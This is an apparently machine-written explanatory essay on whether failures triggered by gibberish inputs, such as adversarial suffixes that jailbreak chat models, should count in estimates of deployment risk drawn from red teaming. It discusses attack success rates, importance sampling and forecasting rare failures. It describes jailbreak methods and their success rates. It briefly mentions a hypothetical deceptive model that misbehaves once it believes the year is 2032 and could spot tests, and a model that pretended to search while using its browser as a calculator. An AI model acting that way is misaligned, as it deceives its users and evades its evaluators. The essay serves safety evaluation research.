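# Should failures triggered by gibberish count when deployment risk is estimated from red-team findings?

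## Red-team findings, deployment risk and gibberish triggers

Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model or system fail. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it before release and increasingly automate the search. The inputs tried in an automated search need not resemble language, so much of what it finds can be gibberish triggers. These are inputs, or parts of inputs, that read as nonsense to people but make the model fail.

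Suppose a red team reports 400 failures, and 350 of them occur only with a string of word fragments and stray punctuation that no customer would ever type. Whoever decides whether to release the model wants an estimate of the harm it will do in use. Counting the 350 in full makes the model look terrible because of inputs it may never receive, but leaving them out discards most of what the red team found.

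A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one, usually by a random draw from those probabilities, appends it and repeats until the reply is complete. Any sequence of tokens is a valid input, so a model will respond to nonsense as readily as to a question. When the draws are random, the same input can produce a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next.

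Many of the failures that red teams look for are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a weapon. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes a jailbreak as a direct attack, meaning the attacker is the system's user. In a prompt injection, the attacker can be a stranger who plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user or operator. (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" for any attack that exploits the way untrusted text is combined with a trusted party's instructions.) Red teams commonly summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of their attempts that make the model fail.

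### Gibberish triggers from 2019 to 2023

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short token sequences that would push a model towards a chosen output regardless of the text beside them. Most of their targets were small, single-purpose systems. Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another model classified whether one sentence follows from another, and adding a single word made it label 99.43% of the valid inferences as contradictions. In a reading test, another sequence made a model answer 72% of "why" questions with a violent phrase the researchers had chosen. Placing a few specific tokens before innocuous openings made GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, generate racist passages.

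Not all of these triggers were nonsense word by word; the one that broke the inference model is a common English word. Many of the longer sequences, though, were gibberish as passages of text, and some later researchers saw that as a weakness of the attack. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple heuristics can catch such ungrammatical sequences, and looks for natural-sounding ones instead. (Gibberish also scores high on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model.)

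Meanwhile, developers had begun to train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and people had begun to write jailbreaks by hand, typically by setting up a scenario that leads the model astray. Automating this work proved difficult. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difficulty largely to text being made of discrete tokens. An attacker can brighten a pixel in an image slightly and see whether that helps, but the search is harder in text because tokens can't be changed by small amounts.

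Their own search produced adversarial suffixes, which are strings that, when added to a request, make the model comply when it would otherwise refuse. The suffixes produced harmful behaviour in Vicuna, an openly available chat model, for 99 of 100 test requests. On a stricter test, which required the model to output an exact target string, they succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 25% for the best earlier automatic method. The researchers also tried suffixes on commercial models whose workings they could not inspect, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. They shared preliminary findings with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

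The 2023 adversarial suffixes differ from the 2019 triggers in a way that matters for estimating risk. A typical 2019 trigger appeared beside innocent text and made the model mishandle it. A 2023 suffix is nonsense added to the end of a legible request for something harmful, so anyone reading the whole input can see what its sender wants.

### Deployment risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". For a model under attack, *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) multiplies the probability of damage by its cost. A deployed language model receives a huge variety of inputs, each with its own chance of going wrong, so estimating its total risk requires calculating this product for each input and adding the results.

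Software engineers use an operational profile, which assigns to each possible input the probability that it will be the next one the software receives. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses such a profile to define an image classifier's failure rate as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong.

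Language models call for two changes. The 1 or 0 has to become a probability, because the same input may fail on one draw and not on another. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability, the probability that one fixed input produces the bad behaviour. And failures differ in how much harm they do, which a plain failure rate ignores. With both changes, the deployment risk per input is

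R = Σₓ p(x) · e(x) · h(x)

where the sum runs over every possible input x, p(x) is the probability that the next input is x, e(x) is the elicitation probability for x, and h(x) is the average harm when the failure happens. Multiplying R by the number of inputs a system receives in a year gives the harm to expect in that year.

The probabilities p(x) make up the deployment distribution, which is a mixture. Most inputs come from people using the system in good faith, and their habits define the user distribution, u(x). Some come from people trying to cause a failure, who have an attacker distribution of their own, t(x). If attackers send a share a of all inputs, then

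p(x) = (1 − a) · u(x) + a · t(x).

Researchers often call an input off-distribution to mean that it is very improbable. The term is useful only if they name the distribution, since a string can be very rare among users but common among attackers.

The harm term, h(x), depends on what the model is connected to. Matt Fredrikson, one of the researchers behind the suffix work, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* that the direct harm from making a chatbot produce objectionable text "may not be especially severe". He worried about autonomous systems operating without human supervision. The same suffix, with the same elicitation probability, would have a much larger h(x) in such a system.

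Suppose a system receives a billion inputs a year. One ordinary way of phrasing a medical question makes up a millionth of those inputs and gets a dangerous answer 1% of the time, which comes to ten dangerous answers a year. A gibberish trigger works 90% of the time but appears only once in 10¹⁵ inputs, so it produces about one dangerous answer every million years.

### What an attack success rate measures

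An attack success rate looks like an estimate of R, or at least of the failure rate inside it, and people treat it as something close to one. According to Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, it influences deployment decisions. They give the formula as

ASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

where N is the number of attack attempts, M(xᵢ) is the model's response to the i-th attack, and E is an evaluator, a program or another language model, that returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one.

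The formula has no p(x) in it. Every attempt weighs 1/N, whether deployment will bring that input hourly or never, and the attempts themselves are whatever the red team chose to make. A team can raise its rate in an afternoon by running more of the attacks that already work. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, compares fifty testers who spend an hour each across many kinds of attack with five experts who spend ten hours each on a single kind. Both plans cost fifty hours. They would cover different ground and could easily yield different success rates for the same model, though nothing about its future users has changed. (Importance sampling, which reweights samples drawn from the wrong distribution, exists for this sort of mismatch, but it needs the right probabilities to put in.)

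The way red teams score repeated tries also hides the elicitation probability. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that many published success rates are the share of *goals* achieved, where a goal is a harmful request that the attacker may have tried hundreds of times. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The number 392 comes from an earlier study, which reported a rate of 0.89 for a method that varies the model's sampling settings and 0.31 for the adversarial-suffix method of Zou and colleagues. The first method had 392 replies per request to pick from, while the suffix method had one. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered and without any attack, to one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They drew 50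 replies to each request at a highly random setting and counted a success if any reply complied, which gave a rate of 0.83.

Then there is the evaluator. If it correctly flags a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failed attacks, and the true success probability is α, the rate to expect is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

When real successes are rare, the second term dominates. If an evaluator catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failed attacks, a true rate of 1% will be measured as nearly 6%. Gibberish may make this worse. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that nonsense suffixes, which work by confusing the model, are more likely to draw rambling, made-up replies that evaluators mistake for compliance. A test of Garak, a widely used open-source program for automated red teaming, shows how large such errors get in practice. Erez and colleagues kept the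 attacks and responses fixed and swapped the evaluator. The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories and on more than half in six, and reported scores could move by up to 33% in either direction.

A success rate also leaves out h(x). Those 160 requests included questions about using adult dating apps and about how adult websites charge their subscribers. Answering these questions does no harm, but each answer raises the rate as much as a working recipe for a nerve agent would.

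The rate can still help rank attacks under identical conditions, but it can't be used to estimate deployment risk. Similarly, *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks* finds older measures of robustness to attack "not immediately applicable to estimate operational risk".

### Three senses of "count"

People can agree on every fact about a gibberish trigger and still disagree about whether it counts, because "counts" can mean at least three things.

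A failure may count by adding to the expected number of harmful events, in which case only the size of its own term in the sum above matters.

A failure triggered by gibberish may be evidence about other failures, even if nobody expects the trigger to appear in real use. Wallace and colleagues argued in 2019 that a sequence which works on any input exposes general patterns in a model's behaviour, and they used their triggers to confirm that the inference models they tested relied on accidental regularities in their training data. Those regularities also affect how the models treat ordinary sentences.

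Finally, a failure may count as a defect worth fixing, which depends partly on what the repair involves. A developer might reasonably fix a flaw that nobody will ever find if the repair takes ten minutes, and leave one that users meet every day if the only known repair would ruin the product. Much red teaming aims to produce a list of such defects rather than any estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe red teaming as a type of "existence proof", useful for raising problems that nobody had thought to look for.

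An estimate of deployment risk depends directly on the expected number of harmful events and indirectly on evidence about other failures. Whether to fix a failure is a separate decision that depends only partly on the estimate.

### The argument for ignoring gibberish

The case for leaving gibberish-triggered failures out of the estimate has four premises.

1. Deployment risk is the harm to expect from the inputs that deployment will bring.
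2. A failure adds to deployment risk only in proportion to the probability of its triggers.
3. Gibberish triggers have negligible probability.
4. Failures on gibberish are no evidence about failures on likely inputs.

Therefore an estimate of deployment risk should ignore failures on gibberish.

*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) says that testers waste their budgets on failures that will hardly ever occur in real operation. It cites a 1984 study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would each have taken some 5,000 years of normal use to appear. It argues that spending a whole testing budget on such bugs is unwise, and that deep learning testers should likewise focus on the inputs that are most probable under the operational profile. A footnote excludes malicious attackers because their behaviour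 is hard to model as a distribution over inputs.

Premise 1 is the definition of R in words. Premise 2 follows from the formula, because when e(x) and h(x) are held fixed, a term in the sum grows or shrinks with p(x). Premise 3 is a factual claim about what people send. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ different strings of twenty tokens, so nobody is going to type a particular one by pressing keys at random. But the premise must also hold for the whole deployment distribution, including attackers, and for all gibberish triggers taken together, because the sum includes every one of them.

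Readers may feel that the argument is complete at this point and that premise 4 is a formality. It isn't. Split the risk into a part that comes from gibberish and a part that comes from everything else:

R = R(gibberish) + R(likely inputs).

Premises 1 to 3 establish that R(gibberish) is close to zero, but they do not establish the size of R(likely inputs), which the person deciding on release does not know. Direct testing may not reveal it. Jones and colleagues observe that a model can behave safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. The decision-maker has to infer R(likely inputs) from the available evidence, and a failure on gibberish might be part of that evidence even if the trigger will never occur again.

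Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new model's safety training is equally likely to be shallow or thorough. A shallow model will cause 20 harmful events a year on ordinary inputs and a thorough one will cause 2, so the expected number before red teaming is 11. Now a red team finds a gibberish trigger. If red teams find one in 90% of shallow models and 30% of thorough ones, the probability that this model is shallow rises from 50% to 75%, and the expected number of harmful events rises from 11 to 15.5. All of those events come from ordinary inputs, so the finding raises the estimate even though the estimate includes no harm from use of the trigger itself.

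If red teams found such triggers in 60% of models of both kinds, finding one would leave the odds even and the expectation at 11. Premise 4 is that real models are like that.

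## Weighting a failure by the probability of its trigger

Premise 2 follows from the sum that defines R, but a red team doesn't have that sum. It must estimate the probability of failure in deployment from a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, which it tried because they seemed likely to break the model. Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by drawing from a distribution in which the event is common, then reweighting each draw.

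### The importance sampling identity

Let f(x) be 1 if input x makes the model fail and 0 if it doesn't. When inputs follow the deployment distribution p, the probability that the next one causes a failure is

P(failure) = Σₓ p(x) · f(x).

Estimating the probability of failure by drawing inputs from p and counting the failures works badly when failures are rare. A thousand draws will almost certainly contain no failures whether the true probability is one in ten billion or one in ten billion billion, which would make the estimate zero in both cases.

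So let the team draw from a proposal distribution q instead. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

P(failure) = Σₓ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q. A team that draws x₁, …, xₙ from q can therefore estimate the failure probability as

P̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The identity involves no approximation. It does require q(x) to be above zero for every failing input that deployment might bring, because otherwise the team could never draw that input. Given that, the estimate is right on average over many repetitions, whatever q the team uses. Replacing f(x) with e(x) · h(x) turns it into an estimate of R. (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same identity to the replies a model might give to one fixed query, which helps with e(x) and leaves p(x) alone.)

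An attack success rate gives every input a weight of 1. It would correctly estimate the probability of failure in deployment if the red team drew its inputs from the same distribution as deployment.

A weight of 10⁻⁹ means that the red team draws the input a billion times as often as deployment does, not that the input has a probability of 10⁻⁹. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ gibberish triggers, each with a deployment probability of 10⁻²⁴, and a search always ends on one of them, with each equally likely. Then q(x) is 10⁻¹⁵ for each trigger and the weight is 10⁻²⁴/10⁻¹⁵, or 10⁻⁹, which is also the combined deployment probability of all 10¹⁵ triggers. Proper weights therefore account for the number of triggers, because a weighted failure represents all the triggers that the search could have found in its place. This answers a possible objection to premise 2, that gibberish strings are individually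 negligible but enormously numerous.

### A thousand red-team draws

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 draws and 300 fail, 290 on gibberish and 10 on fluent prompts. Each gibberish failure has weight 10⁻⁹ and each fluent one has weight 10⁻³.

| Result of the draw | Number of draws | Weight of each | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on gibberish | 290 | 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Failure on a fluent prompt | 10 | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
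| No failure | 700 | any | 0 |

The raw failure rate is 30%. The weighted estimate is about one failure per 100,000 inputs, which is 30,000 times lower. Gibberish accounts for 97% of the failures but only about 0.003% of the weighted estimate.

The team needs only a rough estimate of the gibberish weights. If they were a thousand times too low, gibberish would still supply less than 3% of the corrected total. To supply half of it, each gibberish failure would need a weight of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, some 34,000 times the assumed figure. So far, these figures support ignoring gibberish.

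The whole estimate, however, depends on ten draws, so chance alone gives it a standard error of about a third of its value. If the search had missed those ten prompts, the same calculation would have given 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too low by a factor of 34,000. A team that spends nearly all its effort on gibberish and then gives the gibberish almost no weight will get a tiny estimate whether or not the model is safe.

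The team can partly check its coverage by averaging the weights of all the draws, harmless ones included. Because the probabilities p(x) add up to 1, this average should be about 1. The 300 failures here have a total weight of only 0.01, so the 700 harmless draws should have a total of roughly 1,000. If their total were 5, the team would know that it had sampled only a small part of the inputs that deployment will bring. But passing the check doesn't prove that the team has covered every region containing failures. Missing a region with a thousandth of the deployment probability would lower the average by 0.001, too little to notice, but if every input in that region failed, the true failure rate would be a hundred times the estimate.

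### Wu and Hilton's experiments

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is the most direct test of importance sampling over a language model's inputs. Wu and Hilton did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and presented it at ICLR in 2025. They call the task low probability estimation.

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. Other researchers had trained these on web text and computer code. Wu and Hilton had each model always output its highest-scoring next token, so a given input either produced a particular token or didn't. The "failure" was the appearance of one chosen target token, which was harmless but had to be rare.

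They defined eight input distributions, each of which draws its random tokens independently of one another:

- hexadecimal characters
- capitalised fragments of Python code
- Python tokens ending in a colon
- Python tokens starting with "if"
- "He screamed" or "She screamed", followed by capital letters and punctuation
- English words
- Spanish words and word fragments
- a fixed template that pairs letters with random words starting with them

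One sample from the English distribution begins "ating. is invent School not found from cm". Nearly all the inputs in the experiment are gibberish to a human reader, and gibberish is the expected input under these distributions. The experiment therefore tests the mathematics of estimation, but it can't show how likely real users are to send nonsense.

Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution to learn the true probabilities. For each distribution, they randomly picked 256 target tokens from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hexadecimal distribution had too few such tokens for the two larger models, so they had only 159 and 135 targets. Each estimation method got a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,000) model calls, with which plain sampling would almost never see a target.

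Two of the four methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling tilts the original distribution one position at a time. It uses gradients, which measure how the target's score responds to small changes in the input, to estimate how much each possible token in position i would raise that score on average. Then it makes the helpful tokens more likely:

qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) · exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T).

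Here sᵢ is the estimated effect and T sets the strength of the tilt. The positions remain independent, so q(x) for a whole input is the product of the probabilities at each position. But the method can't represent interactions between tokens, such as a target that scores highly only when the last two tokens match.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling handles interactions by scoring the whole input at once:

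q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T),

where Mₜ(x) is the score that the model gives target t after input x. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly. The method instead takes a random walk, changing one token at a time and accepting or rejecting each change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q(x).

To choose which changes to try when estimating probabilities, Wu and Hilton adapted the search that Zou and colleagues had used to find gibberish adversarial suffixes. The original search favours whatever makes the attack work best, however strange the string. Wu and Hilton's version includes the factor p(x), which pulls the walk back towards inputs that are likely to occur.

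The other two methods estimate the probability without searching for a triggering input. Quadratic Logit Decomposition runs the model on n ordinary samples and records its activations (the numbers inside the network) just before it scores the possible next tokens. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that the parts are fully independent, so any first part can be paired with any second part. This turns n samples into n² synthetic ones, so 65,000 samples give about four billion, enough to register a one-in-a-billion event. The estimate is the share of synthetic samples that produce the target token. Gaussian Logit Difference, a simpler baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then estimates the probability from the curve's tail.

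Wu and Hilton compared the methods using the Itakura–Saito loss. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the loss is

P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores zero. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the measure punishes underestimates much harder. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
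|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (stands in for plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

On average, importance sampling performed best at every model size. The token-by-token version did better on the smallest model and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on how tokens interact. Results also varied a lot by type of input. On the four-layer model, the random walk scored 0.55 (lower is better) on the template prompts, against 2.30 for the token-by-token method, but did worse on Spanish, with 2.19 against 1.66. These were fairly simple samplers, and the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability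 Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that more advanced ones might have done better.

The methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each method's estimates through a curve of the form axᶜ + b before scoring them, and they chose a, b and c using the true probabilities. To guard against overfitting, they scored each token with a curve fitted to the other tokens. But a red team estimating deployment risk has no true probabilities to fit a curve to.

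Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the same benchmark with a loss that stays finite at zero, to score the raw estimates. The two importance sampling methods often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest targets because they had found no input that produced them. Quadratic Logit Decomposition's estimates were too high, most of all for the rarest targets.

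Parulekar and Liu also tried their own method, which breaks a very rare event into a chain of more likely ones. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target, copies and perturbs the rest, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If each of nine rounds keeps one in ten, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. When errors in either direction were penalised roughly equally, this method performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it is biased upward. They suggest that people auditing for catastrophic failures may prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

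Even the reference values are imprecise at the bottom of the range. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 2³² samples, so the estimate treated as its true probability has a relative standard error of 48%.

Importance sampling over inputs seems to be able to beat plain sampling by a useful margin, but it also seems fragile even under very favorable conditions. The models were tiny, the failure was a single token, and Wu and Hilton knew the input distribution p exactly because they had defined it themselves.

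### Why red teams rarely have usable weights

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if someone can compute the ratios p(x)/q(x), but for most red teaming nobody can. Nobody knows how likely a human tester is to write a particular prompt. An ordinary suffix search generates many candidate strings, keeps the best and repeats, so the chance that it ends on a given string depends on every sequence of steps that could lead to it. When an attacking language model rewrites its prompt after each refusal, software can compute the probability of each rewrite given the previous attempt, but the probability of the final prompt is a sum over all the conversations that could have produced it.

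Redesigning the search as a sampler fixes this, as the Metropolis–Hastings method shows, but the sampler needs p(x) at every step. Independent tokens made p(x) trivial to compute. For anything closer to real prompts, Wu and Hilton suggest defining the distribution with a separate generative model. We discuss later how well such a model matches what people send.

Without q, a team that knows p(x) can still add it up over the distinct failures it has found to get a lower bound on the true failure probability. For a handful of twenty-token nonsense strings, that bound will be practically zero whether the model is good or terrible.

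Even when the weights can be computed, a few very large ones can dominate the estimate. Suppose the 1,000-draw example also includes a region where every input causes a failure. One in 1,000 deployment inputs comes from this region, but only one in 10,000 red-team draws does, so each draw from it has a weight of 10. The true failure probability is now about 10⁻³. Roughly 90% of the time, 1,000 draws will miss the region, and the team will report 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times too low. In most of the remaining cases, the team will hit the region once, which adds 10/1,000 to the estimate and makes it ten times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but that doesn't make it reliable for a red team that does the exercise only once.

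Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that under fairly general conditions it takes about exp(D) draws to avoid this problem, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target distribution and q. D is the average, over inputs from the target distribution, of the logarithm of how much likelier each input is under the target than under q. For rare failures, the target is the distribution of *failing* inputs in deployment. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies the result to rare events and notes that with too few draws the estimate is very probably too low, because the inputs that hold most of the weight haven't come up yet.

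For text, the exponential makes the required number of draws very large even when the mismatch between q and the target is mild. Suppose that each token of a typical failing prompt is twice as likely under the target as under q. A twenty-token prompt then requires about 2²⁰ draws, or a million, and a hundred-token prompt requires about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. A search that mostly produces gibberish is much further than that from the fluent prompts on which a deployed model might fail, so it is a very poor proposal distribution for estimating how often the model will fail, even if it is good at finding failures.

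The review *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes several ways to handle highly variable weights, such as capping every weight at some maximum. Capping steadies the estimate but can only lower it, and underestimating deployment risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. Drawing more samples from the same q will also steady the estimate eventually, but it won't account for inputs that q can never produce. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a similar distinction for rare failures in general, between gaps in the evidence that more data can close and gaps that it can't.

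Weights also go out of date. Wu and Hilton study rare outputs partly because an input that is rare today can become much more common, especially if somebody chooses it on purpose. In the original 1,000-draw example, if one reliable gibberish trigger spread to one in 100,000 inputs, it would double the estimated failure rate. Premise 2 would still hold, but the team would have to discard the old weight.

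### Finding a trigger and estimating its probability

Although importance sampling needs the search to succeed, estimating a trigger's probability is a different task from finding the trigger, rather than an easier or harder version of it, as an example from Wu and Hilton shows. SHA-256 is a hash function, which scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Computing the hash is quick, but no practical method exists for working backwards from a hash to an input. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of whatever it receives, and we want to know how likely it is to output one particular string.

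No search will find an input that produces a particular 256-bit output, so an importance sampler will estimate the probability of that output as zero. The probability is still easy to estimate, because if the inputs are varied enough, the outputs behave like random strings, and any particular one has a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷.

That number is negligible, but a variant of the example gives one large enough to matter. Suppose that a model fails whenever the hash of its input starts with twenty zero bits. About one input in a million qualifies, so a system that receives a billion inputs a year will fail around 950 times. Gradients don't help a red team find these inputs, because an input's hash doesn't show how close the input is to one that triggers the failure. Searching is no better than trying inputs at random, and 65,000 tries have only about a 6% chance of finding a failure.

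Searches for adversarial suffixes succeed, sometimes quickly, but their success doesn't show how often the suffixes will occur in deployment. How hard a failure is to find doesn't determine how common it will be. So a red team's count of gibberish triggers, whether large or zero, is a poor guide to the failure probability unless something else connects the two.

Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes a less artificial case than hash functions, a deceptive model that behaves well until it becomes convinced that the year is 2032. Testers could feed it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and conclude that it was being tested. Hilton suggests that testers could randomise the details they can't fake convincingly, such as the name of the president, and then estimate the probability of misbehaviour over the whole range of possibilities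 without constructing a convincing article.

An audience member asked why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should represent the probability on an adversarial one. Hilton replied that testers have to come up with plausible situations anyway, but wasn't sure this was a very good answer. The exchange matters for deployment risk because a deliberately broad distribution is useful for discovering whether a failure is possible, but the probability of failure under that distribution can't go into R until someone has related it to p.

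### Estimates that don't require a search

If searching is the weak point, the natural alternative is to work out the failure probability from the model's internal structure, which is the main research programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose that a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once, each has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the model shows them to be independent. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this directly, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million runs, and nobody has to see a catastrophe or produce an input that causes one.

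The programme rests on a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, for any type of network there should be an algorithm that takes a short enough explanation of a particular network's structure and estimates that network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. The idea is that the algorithm deduces its answer from how the network works and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

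Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, the only explanation available predicts an average output of zero, and the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm has to estimate 100/2ⁿ, because it counts each tested input only for its own share of the total until someone supplies a structural reason for the pattern.

Under Premise 2, each failure in a bare list of gibberish failures likewise counts in proportion to its own probability. Someone taking the mechanistic approach would add that a hundred surprising results in a row probably have a cause, and that finding it may change the estimate a great deal.

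The strongest result so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are plain networks in which each layer of units feeds the next. The study used untrained MLPs with random weights, and their inputs were random numbers from a bell curve. The algorithm estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input. It starts from the cumulants of the input distribution (means, variances, correlations and their higher-order relatives) and calculates approximately how each layer transforms them, through to the output.

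In one experiment, the rare event was an output above a high threshold in a network with four hidden layers of 256 units. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Random sampling with that much computation is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/5,695. The algorithm's error was still under 30% of the true value at probabilities a hundred times lower than that, around two in a million. It beat every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

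That is an advance on sampling, but in a setting that has little in common with a chatbot. Even for random networks, the method's advantage shrinks as layers are added, and in networks with eight hidden layers its most elaborate version did worse than sampling. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC calls the result part of a "base case", by analogy with a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. Training creates specific structure that the present approximations ignore. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms for random networks and describes the problem for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

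A solution for trained networks would not remove the need for p either. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of the group's researchers, lists handling real input distributions, such as the inputs that ChatGPT receives, among the missing ingredients, and says the group has spent very little time on it. Analysing a model's weights may one day reveal how the model would treat any given kind of request, but according to the overview, researchers will always have to measure how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice.

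## Forecasting rare failures at deployment scale

Premise 1 defines deployment risk as the harm to expect from the inputs a model will receive in deployment. The obvious way to estimate it is to test a new model on a sample of those inputs and ignore strange strings. A company that already runs a popular chatbot has its users' conversations, so it can measure how often people ask for homework help, for example.

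### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often unreleased OpenAI models would misbehave in real use. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, stopped each one at a message from the user, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. The share of bad replies was the forecast, which they compared with the actual rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

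OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median prediction error of a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, and OpenAI also had a set of difficult prompts for it, made up of real messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while the difficult prompts predicted it in 7, about as well as chance. Thirteen cases are few, but the result is a warning about red-team findings in general. Although these prompts were readable and came from real users, selecting them for causing failures made them a poor guide to whether failures would become more common.

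The method has also produced large errors. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product. Matching the set-up proved harder than getting the inputs roughly right. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error for that model would have been a factor of about 2.5.

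Replaying conversations gives gibberish the weight it has in the sampled traffic, since any nonsense that users typed is in the sample at its natural rate. (The sample left out traffic from OpenAI's programming interface, though, which is the likeliest route for strings that a machine composed.)

The method can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. If a million replays produced no failures, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI concludes that red teaming remains necessary for such risks. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the skew, which would be importance sampling starting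 from real traffic.

### What "negligible" means at a billion requests a day

If each request has a probability p of causing a failure, n requests cause n · p failures on average, and the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per request, a million requests produce one failure on average, but there is a 37% chance that they produce none. The chance of at least one failure is 63%, made up of a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more.

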